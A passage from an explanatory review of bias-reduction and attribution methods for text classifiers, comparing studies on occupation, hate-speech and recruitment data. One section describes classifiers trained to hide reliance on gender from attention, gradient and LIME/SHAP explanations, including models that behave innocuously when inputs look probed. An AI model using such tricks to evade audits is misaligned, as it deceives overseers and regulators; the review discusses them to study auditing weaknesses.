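| Nurse | 11 (0.939) | 2 (0.932) | 2 (0.762) | 4 (0.932) |
| Attorney | 2 (0.943) | 0 (0.942) | 1 (0.702) | 0 (0.940) |
| Journalist | 3 (0.886) | 2 (0.887) | 1 (0.528) | 1 (0.886) |
| Physician | 2 (0.936) | 0 (0.939) | 0 (0.823) | 1 (0.941) |

They report that word deletion reduced reliance on gender words by 79% on average, the mean of reductions of 82%, 100%, 33% and 100%. In both 100% reductions, the list went from two gender words to none. If one gender word had stayed in the attorney list, the average would have been 66%. Across the four occupations, the original classifiers had 18 gender words in total, of which 4 remained after deletion, 4 after projection and 6 with the attention penalty. These numbers are too close to rank the methods, especially since GPT-3.5 sometimes labels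 words wrongly.

The counts for all nine protected characteristics are larger and more informative. Deleting all the protected words that NLPGuard had found reduced the total from 117 to 69. The attention penalty reduced the total to 87 but increased the count for physicians from 24 to 28. Projection could not be used here because the dataset has labels only for gender.

As with toxicity, the count leaves out words that lower a score. In Romanov and colleagues' classifier, "she" and "her" had large negative weights for "surgeon". Greco and colleagues don't report gender-swap results or true positive rate gaps for these classifiers, so it is unknown whether any of the three methods made the classifiers treat men and women more alike.

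### How much accuracy does projection cost?

In the table, projection seems to reduce performance far more than the other methods do. Greco and colleagues report that it reduces performance by 10% on average, but the F1 scores in their table fall by 17.7, 24.1, 35.8 and 11.3 points, an average of 22. The score for journalists, 0.528, is barely above that of a classifier that never predicts "journalist", which would score just under 0.5.

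Projection is probably not responsible for the whole loss. Greco and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters for the other classifiers, but for projection they froze the pre-trained BERT and trained only a final layer on the projected vectors. A frozen BERT would probably have done worse even without projection, but they did not test this. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze BERT in their experiment on biographies, but did so both with and without projection, so their comparison is fair. For practical use, Ravfogel and colleagues recommend training the whole network on the task first, then applying the projection and retraining the last layer.

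Other researchers have found smaller losses on the same biographies. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) tested null-space projection with BERT in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports results for LEACE, a later linear method designed to change the vectors as little as possible. The table shows accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, both in per cent.

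| Study and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues, null-space projection | 80.9 | 75.2 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, null-space projection | 79.9 | 78.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| *Preserving Task-Relevant Information*, LEACE | 81.3 | 81.1 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| The same, with the last layer retrained | 81.6 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 13.1 |

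The experiments differ, but the larger loss of accuracy comes with the larger reduction in the gap. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) also tests null-space projection on frozen BERT, and its result fits this pattern, with a gap of 7.9 and an accuracy of 74.3%. Accuracy losses of zero to six points are not directly comparable with Greco and colleagues' losses in macro F1, but they suggest that much of the 22-point loss came from comparing a frozen model with a fine-tuned one.

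Zhu and colleagues object to projection for another reason. It narrowed the gap but lowered the true positive rate for both women (from 80.6% to 78.9%) and men (from 78.7% to 76.8%). In about half of the occupations, the classifier became worse at recognising the group that the method was supposed to help. A smaller gap doesn't help female surgeons if the classifier overlooks more of them than before and the gap closes only because it overlooks even more men.

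Newer methods are also designed to remove the gender information that non-linear models can find. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's vectors to about 56%, close to chance, while keeping occupation accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, an earlier non-linear method kept occupation accuracy at only 56% to 61%. Hiding gender this thoroughly therefore lowers occupation accuracy much less than it used to, though 74% is still below what ordinary classifiers achieve.

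### Prompted language models on the same biographies

Recent studies have prompted language models to classify the biographies instead of training a classifier, and the gaps persist. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 classified 72.4% of the biographies correctly in a reduced version of the dataset, with a combined true positive rate gap of 28.5 points. Five existing methods for reducing bias left this gap between 25.9 and 30.4 points. The paper reports a stronger effect for its own method.

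A small difference between the jobs a model predicts for women and for men can simply mean that the model is bad at the task. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) measured this difference for 16 small open models prompted with 30,000 biographies. One version of SmolLM2 had a difference of 13.3% but was right about only 28.7% of the biographies, while Qwen2.5 had a difference of 28.3% and was right about 47.1%. Even a perfect classifier would show a difference on this measure, because women and men in the dataset have different jobs.

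### Masking gendered words in a recruitment tool

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether word attributions can find the proxies that a fixed list misses. They used 24,000 artificial résumés that combined biographies from Bias in Bios with seven qualifications, such as education and experience. Each résumé had a fair score, calculated from the qualifications and the job sector, and a biased score that disadvantaged women. The team trained a scoring tool on the biased scores and shortlisted the 500 best candidates. The tool did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from the biography through a frozen BERT or RoBERTa model.

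They then used Integrated Gradients to find the 20 most influential words in each résumé, and compared the most frequent of these words for women and men in each sector. The lists included the pronouns that De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted by hand and, for women, "husband", "children" and "family". In the education sector, "psychology" and "health" appeared for women, and "technology", "engineering" and "economics" for men. They replaced the names and the words they had identified as gendered with BERT's or RoBERTa's mask symbol, and retrained the tool on the same biased scores.

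In the table, the ratio is the number of women on the shortlist divided by the number of men, or the reverse if there are more women. Recall is the share of the candidates with the best fair scores who made the shortlist.

| Scoring tool | Ratio, BERT | Recall, BERT | Ratio, RoBERTa | Recall, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on fair scores | 0.946 | 78.2% | 0.916 | 75.2% |
| Trained on biased scores | 0.441 | 71.2% | 0.493 | 69.8% |
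| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 0.969 | 75.4% | 0.961 | 73.0% |

Masking produced a nearly balanced shortlist, although the training scores were still biased. It also improved the selection. With BERT, recall rose from 54.8% to 76.4% for women and fell from 87.6% to 74.4% for men, many of whom had benefited from the bias.

The team also tried adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict gender from the tool's internal vectors and trains the tool to prevent this. Although this removed gender more completely, the shortlists were less even, with ratios of 0.845 and 0.831. Recall was higher, at 83.0% and 80.0%.

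The artificial data made the task easier than it would be in real recruitment. The researchers added the bias themselves, and the fair scores were balanced between women and men, so hiding gender could remove the bias without hiding a real difference in qualifications. In real résumés, a word like "engineering" can both hint at gender and be a good reason to hire someone. The researchers also chose the words and measured the results on the same résumés, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. They did not compare the method with deleting only the standard list of pronouns and names, so it is unclear how much the extra words found by Integrated Gradients contributed.

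## Testing whether word attributions reveal and reduce bias

NLPGuard and the attribution penalties both assume that a word's attribution shows how much a classifier relies on it. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in hate speech detection by comparing attributions with the results of identity swaps. They asked whether attributions can be used to find a model's biased predictions, to choose the fairest of several models, and to reduce bias as a training penalty.

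The researchers used Civil Comments and the data from Jigsaw's 2019 competition on unintended bias. Both come from the same archive of comments on news sites, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. The researchers kept comments that mention only one group of each kind: Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments that use slurs for these groups, because a slur can be a good reason to flag a comment.

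They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three small language models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They excluded models that reason before answering, because the attributions fell mostly on the model's intermediate text rather than on the comment. The findings may therefore not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Sensitive token reliance and individual unfairness

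The study covers 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, including occlusion, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. Some variants differ only in how they combine scores. Gradient methods score each number in a word's vector separately, and the analyst has to combine these into one score for the word. The mean keeps their signs, so positive and negative scores cancel. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, measures only their size. For scores of +0.3 and −0.3, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is 0.42.

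If a comment *x* contains several identity terms, and aⱼ is the attribution of the *j*-th term towards the predicted class, then

sensitive token reliance(x) = the aⱼ with the largest absolute value

A comment in which "black" has an attribution of +0.10 and "African" one of −0.25 therefore has a reliance of −0.25.

Individual unfairness measures what an identity swap does to the prediction:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups|

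Here f is the probability of the class the model predicted for the original comment, and x′ is the comment rewritten to mention another group. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.60 probability of being toxic, and gives the versions about Christians and Jews 0.20 and 0.30. The two rewritten versions average 0.25, so the individual unfairness is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

Garg and colleagues' swap gap averages the absolute differences, whereas individual unfairness averages the scores first, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If the original text scores 0.50 and the swapped versions score 0.30 and 0.70, individual unfairness is zero. Such canceling can happen only with religion, since race and gender each have only one alternative group here.

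### Finding biased predictions within one model

If attributions reveal bias, comments with high reliance should also have high individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for each combination of group and predicted class, and averaged the absolute values. The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
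|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion worked best for BERT, and the L2 variants worked best for Qwen3-4B. The variants based on the mean did worse, probably because they must also capture the direction of each word's effect. The pattern was similar for other attributes and models, and in a smaller test on the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about women and men.

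The researchers conclude that attributions can effectively detect biased predictions. This fairly describes the results for BERT, where reliance accounts for roughly 44% of the variation in unfairness (a correlation of 0.66). For Qwen3-4B, it accounts for only about 10%, even with the best method.

Occlusion's success with BERT is not very surprising, because it is nearly the same experiment as a swap. Both measure the change in the output, but occlusion removes the identity term instead of replacing it. A developer who already has a list of identity terms could run the swaps. Attributions are more useful when swaps are hard to write or the list is incomplete. To test an incomplete list, the researchers calculated reliance from a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but still measured unfairness with 222 words per gender. The correlations hardly changed, but pronouns are among the most common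 gendered words, so this is an easier test than leaving out a whole group.

The usual check on an attribution method was a poor guide to whether the method can find bias. In this check, as in Greco and colleagues' deletion test for NLPGuard, researchers mask the words with the highest attribution scores and measure how far the prediction falls. A larger fall means the attributions are more faithful, or closer to what the model uses. For BERT, the faithfulness score was 10.7 for the mean variant of Integrated Gradients and 4.8 for the L2 variant, yet the L2 variant was better at finding biased predictions. Given the table, Greco and colleagues' choice of Integrated Gradients over SHAP looks reasonable, but the deletion test alone could not have justified it.

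Attributions may also help people who audit a model. Six annotators looked at attributions for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw absolute occlusion scores. The correlation was only 0.12 with the L2 variant of input × gradient, which multiplies each number in a word's vector by its gradient, although annotators found these explanations the easiest to interpret. The study is too small to rank the methods, but it gives a reason not to choose an explanation method just because people find it clear.

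### Language models as judges of bias

A simpler approach is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. They used two models as judges: Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the answer. In the other, they asked it for the five words that had most influenced the answer, and flagged the prediction if an identity term was among them. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient L2 scores.

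| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient L2, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged few predictions, and the ones it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed most of the unfairness. The half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores contained about 98% of the unfairness.

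Some of that result may come from the model's confidence and not from its use of identity terms. When a model is nearly certain of its answer, swapping any word barely changes the probability, and the gradients of the probability are small for every word. A gradient score can then predict unfairness by separating uncertain predictions from confident ones. Normalised attribution scores worked less well than raw ones in the study, which fits this explanation. Testing how well confidence alone predicts unfairness would show how much the gradient scores add.

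The comparison also favoured attributions because the researchers used one of the methods that had already done best for this model. Both judges were much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could detect, especially one that could run its own swaps.

### Choosing the fairest of several models

Attributions did much worse at comparing models. For BERT and RoBERTa, the candidates were an ordinary classifier and six versions trained with different methods for reducing bias. For each language model, the candidates were four prompts. Using 200 to 500 validation comments, Wang and colleagues ranked the candidates by average absolute reliance, then checked whether this ranking matched the one by individual unfairness on the test comments. As a baseline, they also ranked the candidates by swapping identities in the same validation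 comments.

Some attribution methods worked well in some cases, such as gradient L2 with BERT for race and religion, but none consistently matched the baseline. For the language models, the swaps put all four prompts in the right order. Swaps also often take less computing time than attributions, so attributions have little advantage for this purpose.

Attributions can find the biased predictions of one model but fail to compare two models. The researchers suggest this may be because methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave. In a hypothetical example, a comment's attribution is always twice its unfairness in model A and five times its unfairness in model B. Attributions then identify the most biased predictions perfectly within each model.

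| Model | Average attribution | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Someone who compares the average attributions would choose model A, although model B is fairer.

Attributions did no better than chance at predicting which models would have the smallest differences in accuracy and error rates between groups, and neither did the same differences measured on the validation comments. These differences evidently vary a lot from one sample of a few hundred comments to another, so a small change in them after mitigation is weak evidence that the mitigation had an effect.

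### A trade-off between swaps and error rates

Before testing attributions as a penalty, Wang and colleagues measured how well existing methods reduce bias. They report group differences as a disparity:

disparity = Σ |m_g − m̄|

Here m_g is the error rate for group *g*, m̄ is the average over the groups, and the sum covers all groups. With two groups, this equals the difference between their rates.

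None of the existing methods improved every measure. The measures conflicted most clearly for counterfactual data augmentation, which adds swapped copies of the training comments. The table shows its effect on race bias in Civil Comments for classifiers trained only on comments about race and for classifiers trained on all three attributes. All numbers are in percentage points.

| Classifier | Individual unfairness | False positive disparity | False negative disparity |
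|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, race only | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 10.0 → 18.5 |
| BERT, all attributes | 3.99 → 0.60 | 0.0 → 6.4 | 8.4 → 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, race only | 2.56 → 0.82 | 2.8 → 6.4 | 15.5 → 15.9 |
| RoBERTa, all attributes | 4.14 → 1.13 | 2.2 → 5.9 | 13.6 → 18.8 |

In the first row, augmentation removed 84% of the effect of swapping racial terms, far more than Garg and colleagues achieved with simpler networks. But the false negative disparity, which is the gap between the two racial groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier missed, nearly doubled, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.8%. Both disparities rose in all four classifiers, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the false negative disparity barely changed in one.

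The study does not explain the conflict. People may attack the two groups in different ways, and the identity term may have helped the classifier catch abuse of one group that is harder to recognise from the other words. A classifier that treats the terms alike would then miss more of that abuse, making its errors more unequal even though it relied less on race.

### Attributions as a training penalty

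For the third test, the researchers added the average size of the identity terms' attributions to the training loss, much as Liu and Avci did with Integrated Gradients in 2019. They tried several penalty strengths and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on the validation comments.

The penalties consistently reduced the false negative disparity. They also reduced individual unfairness for race, the accuracy disparity for gender, and all the group disparities for religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Penalties based on attention and on input × gradient gave the best overall balance.

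For race in BERT, using Integrated Gradients with one version of the penalty reduced the false negative disparity from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But individual unfairness fell only from 3.6 to 3.0, and the false positive disparity rose from 1.0 to more than 3 points.

These numbers also don't all come from the same classifier, because Wang and colleagues selected a separate model for each fairness measure. The model with the lowest false negative disparity may not have the lowest individual unfairness, so a developer, who has to deploy a single classifier, may not get all the improvements at once.

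Combining methods reduced the effect of swaps much more than using either alone. For race, individual unfairness was 1.47 with one version of the input × gradient penalty, 0.55 with augmentation, and 0.001 with both. However, a classifier that gave every text the same score would also be unaffected by swaps. The researchers do not list accuracy alongside these results, so it is unclear whether the classifier could still recognise hate speech.

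### Training a model to hide its reliance

A penalty on attributions might only make a model look less biased. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians, using biographies from Bias in Bios. To encourage reliance on gender, they removed 90% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male physicians. They then added a penalty on attention to gender words:

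R = −λ log(1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of attention on gender words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if half of the attention is on gender words and 0.01λ if 1% is.

BERT's average attention to gender words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Deleting the gender words reduced accuracy to 95.0%, so the model must still have been using them despite placing almost no attention on them. In a recurrent network, gender information can pass into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention step, and the network can then attend to those words instead. Pruthi and colleagues showed highlighted words from such networks to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's.

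Other attribution methods are vulnerable too. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained classifiers for tabular data with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to a sensitive feature such as gender. In census data, Integrated Gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before retraining and for about five people afterward. The sensitive features also fell in the rankings of five other methods, including SHAP and LIME. Across the datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 6 points. Group fairness metrics improved for some features and worsened for others.

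The retrained models were still more accurate than models that received the same value of the sensitive feature for everyone, which suggests that they still used it. The score may be flat around the two values that represent women and men but change somewhere between them. The gradient would then be close to zero at both values, but an identity swap would reveal the model's reliance on the feature by changing the decision.

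LIME and SHAP both query a model with artificially altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building classifiers that make biased decisions on real data but behave innocuously when an input looks altered. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still treats this vulnerability to manipulation as one of the field's most significant findings.

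Wang and colleagues responded to this objection by repeating their first test on BERT classifiers trained with attribution penalties for race. Occlusion and most of the L2 variants could still find the biased predictions. Attention-based methods became much less effective, especially when the penalty also used attention. Integrated Gradients became less reliable when the penalty used gradients.

This is reassuring for a developer who uses a penalty in good faith and then checks the result with a different kind of attribution. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because the researchers chose classifiers that swaps affected little, whereas a dishonest developer would look for one that relies heavily on identity but has low attributions. The researchers did not test such a model, and they acknowledge that their findings may not hold under deliberate manipulation. A developer might also manipulate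 occlusion scores, because masked words are easy for a model to recognise. A well-written identity swap is harder for a model to treat differently because it looks like an ordinary comment.

### Explanations that work better for some groups

Even without manipulation, attributions may be more accurate for one group than for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that simple models that explain a more complex one by imitating it matched it significantly more closely for some demographic groups than for others.

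In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in text classifiers. They applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and used seven measures of the explanations' quality. Four of these measure faithfulness, for instance by how far the prediction changes when the highest-scoring words are removed. The other three measure how complex the explanations are and how much they change when the input changes slightly. They compared texts about women with texts about men for every combination of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, which made 5,040 comparisons. Explanation quality differed significantly in 72.4% of these, and in 54.8% the difference also reached a conventional threshold for a small effect.

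Neither gender consistently had the better explanations. Which gender had the more faithful explanations depended more on the model than on the attribution method. Integrated Gradients, which NLPGuard uses, had the fewest notable differences between genders, but still had them in 49% of comparisons.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences that differed only in their gendered words. More than 80% of the comparisons still showed significant differences, so they argue that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the problem.

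The task allows another explanation, because the label in these sentences was gender itself. A model could learn to predict "male" when a sentence contains "he" and "female" otherwise. Removing "he" would then change the prediction but removing "she" would not, so the two genders would get different faithfulness scores even if the attributions were correct. The text version of the COMPAS data, in which the model predicts reoffending, is closer to ordinary use. On that data, the two standard faithfulness measures differed significantly between women and men in 63% of runs, but two newer measures, which partly mask words instead of removing them, did so in fewer than 40%. Explanations probably differ in quality between women and men in many classifiers, but the headline figure overstates how often this would happen when the classifier isn't predicting gender.

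When an attribution method is less faithful for one group than for the other, an auditor can't assume that the same score indicates the same reliance for both. If the method underestimates the influence of "she" more than "he", a developer who ranks words by attribution will delete or penalise the wrong ones.

Explanations written by language models raise a similar concern. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn SHAP scores into explanations for people affected by a classifier's decision, such as a refusal of credit. Some groups received more false statements because particular values in their profiles led the models to make plausible but wrong claims. When the prompt revealed a protected attribute, the models explained less to some disadvantaged groups or described their cases more negatively. Using a more faithful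 model removed the difference in false statements, and withholding the attribute removed most of the difference in tone and amount of explanation.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports that explanations of identical decisions differ when the person's name or group changes, with an average difference in length of 30 words. This is weaker evidence because the main test is whether the absolute difference between two explanations is greater than zero, which would be true of almost any two different texts. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would show how much of the variation is related to demographics.

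### Comparing a model before and after mitigation

Many mitigation studies compare a model's attributions before and after a change. Alves and colleagues, for example, averaged several classifiers and took lower attributions for the chosen words as evidence of success. But the mitigated model is a different model from the original, and attributions failed as a way to compare models in Wang and colleagues' tests. Lower attributions could mean that the model relies less on identity, or only that the scale of its attributions has changed.

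Attributions may still detect a strong intervention against a strong bias. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise smiles, using photos in which smiling was artificially correlated with wearing a necktie, which they treated as the protected attribute. Methods that retrained the model or edited its internal features generally made error rates more equal and moved the attributions away from the necktie. Adjusting the decision threshold left the attributions unchanged, as expected, because it does not alter how the model calculates its score. The study did not test whether attributions can rank several partly corrected models.

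The findings on hate speech do not directly refute NLPGuard's results, because Wang and colleagues tested the average size of the attributions, whereas Greco and colleagues counted the protected words among the 400 most influential. The count depends only on how the words rank, so it would stay the same if retraining doubled every attribution. This avoids the problem in the example of models A and B. However, Wang and colleagues did not test whether such a count can identify the fairer of two models. Their results are a reason to check the count against identity swaps before using it, as Greco and colleagues propose, to compare classifiers.

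## Removing gender features inside an occupation classifier

Attribution methods can score a model's internal features as well as the words in its input. Suppose one feature is active whenever a biography is about a woman, whether the clue is "she", "Mrs" or a first name. A developer can measure how much that feature contributes to the prediction "nurse" and then switch it off. The developer doesn't need a list of gender words, but must be able to recognise what the features represent.

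### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidates for removal are the individual numbers in a model's vectors, often called neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it was more related to gender or to occupation.

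They therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is its activation, or how strongly it is present in this vector. The constant b is the same for every vector, and ε is the part of the vector not included in the sum. Training minimises the size of ε plus λ times the sum of the |fᵢ|, which pushes most activations to zero. In an invented example, the vector for "she" in "she teaches nursing" might be 2.1 times a feature for female pronouns plus 0.8 times a feature for nursing. Setting the 2.1 to zero removes the pronoun feature and leaves the nursing feature unchanged.

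The autoencoder learns its features from unlabelled text, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one represents. Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for different parts of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Machine learning researchers gave the features that mattered most for classifying biographies an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. Other people might find the features harder to understand.

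### The steps of SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Train a classifier on top of the language model.
2. Estimate how much each internal feature affects the classifier's loss on the training texts, and keep the features with the largest effects.
3. Have a person look at the passages where each of these features is most active, and at the words that become more or less likely when it is removed. The person decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
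4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same texts.

The effect of a feature is

effect(fᵢ) = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

where m is the loss, −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Switching off more than 600,000 features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with a version of Integrated Gradients that uses ten steps between zero and the feature's actual value.

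### When gender and occupation coincide

The main experiment used biographies from Bias in Bios, with a training set containing only male professors and female nurses. Gender and occupation therefore predict the labels equally well. Null-space projection would not help here, because any direction that separates men from women in this data also separates professors from nurses.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives three measures in per cent. Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender when "nurse" is counted as "woman" and "professor" as "man", so a perfect occupation classifier would score 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

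| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, last layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
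| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Judging by its scores and the equal size of the four groups, it correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

The ranking in step 2 left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. One of the 55 was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely to follow. They kept a feature that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

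Removing the 55 features more than tripled worst-group accuracy. Retraining on the same biased biographies then brought it within three points of the classifier trained on balanced data, so the classifier evidently had little opportunity to relearn gender from the remaining features. Choosing the 55 features by human judgement also worked better than choosing them by their effect on gender accuracy, perhaps because some features that strongly affect gender accuracy also help the classifier recognise the job.

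The concept bottleneck represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The developer therefore specifies what the classifier may use instead of what it may not, and must know the relevant concepts in advance. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without first knowing what they are. Their experiment is a weak test of this claim because they judged the features themselves and knew that the unintended signal was gender.

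### Ten word-level features

Much of SHIFT's success in this experiment came from features for individual words. Ten of the 55 features belong to the autoencoder at the model's input, where each vector still represents a single word without its context. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that removing only those ten gave an occupation accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, which kept about nine-tenths of the improvement from removing all 55 on both measures. Removing only the features from later parts of the model gave 84% and 58.5%.

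The post also reports a simpler way to produce an unbiased classifier, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then train an ordinary linear classifier on Pythia's vectors. SHIFT may therefore have achieved little here that deleting those words could not.

This may seem surprising, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting gender words from biographies left large gaps between women and men. But their data covered 28 occupations, including similar ones such as surgeon and physician. Biographies of nurses and professors use very different words, so once the pronouns are gone, words about the job are probably the easiest clue left for the classifier to use. An experiment with two similar occupations would be a better test of whether SHIFT can remove proxies that a word list misses.

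### Word clouds and crowdworkers

An earlier method, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), let people with no special training choose which features to remove. The researchers trained small convolutional networks with only 30 internal features each. Each feature responds to phrases of two to four words, so they could display it as a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most.

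Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, or "it could be either". The researchers told them not to treat gender words as evidence for a class. If the majority's choice differed from the class the network used the feature to predict, the researchers disabled the feature and retrained the last layer.

They tested the method on biographies of surgeons and nurses and on tweets labelled abusive or not. The gaps in the table use Dixon and colleagues' measure, which adds up how far the error rates for texts about women and texts about men differ from the overall error rate. In the stricter version, one annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gender word.

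| Data and version | Macro F1 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, crowd's choices | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, stricter version | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Tweets, original | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Tweets, crowd's choices | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Tweets, stricter version | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

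The crowd's choices cut the false negative gap by more than half on the biographies but made both gaps larger on the tweets. The stricter version reduced the gaps slightly, but it disabled 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 by four points.

Many features combined gender with the content the classifier was supposed to detect. Some responded to phrases like "she supervises nursing students" in the biographies or "these girls are terrible" in the tweets. The crowdworkers reasonably judged these features relevant, so they stayed in the classifier. Retraining may then have given them more weight, which would explain why the gaps for tweets grew.

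Sparse autoencoders should separate such mixtures better, because they have far more features to divide the content among. But *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar problem in image models, where the features represented "human + male" and "human + female" rather than gender alone. Removing these features also removed information about hair, which the classifiers needed. The paper proposes removing the difference between the male and female features, which preserves what they share.

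### Better features and faster selection

SHIFT can remove only what the autoencoder has learned to represent. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) therefore continued training the autoencoders on text similar to the biographies. They found this text by using five biographies to search a large text collection for related passages, which totaled about 8 million words and word fragments.

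Muhamed and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy without retraining rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 76.0% comes from Marks and colleagues, who judged the features by hand. Muhamed and colleagues chose features using labels from balanced data, which SHIFT is designed to work without. They also tried removing different numbers of features, from 1 to 200, and kept the best result. After the last layer was retrained, the advantage almost disappeared, at 89.5% compared with 89.0%.

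Their specialised autoencoders helped more when there were fewer features. With only an eighth of the features, SHIFT with retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with the ordinary autoencoders and 88.5% with the specialised ones. However, the researchers trained the specialised autoencoders further after removing features, but not the ordinary ones. Further training on any text might have recovered part of the lost accuracy.

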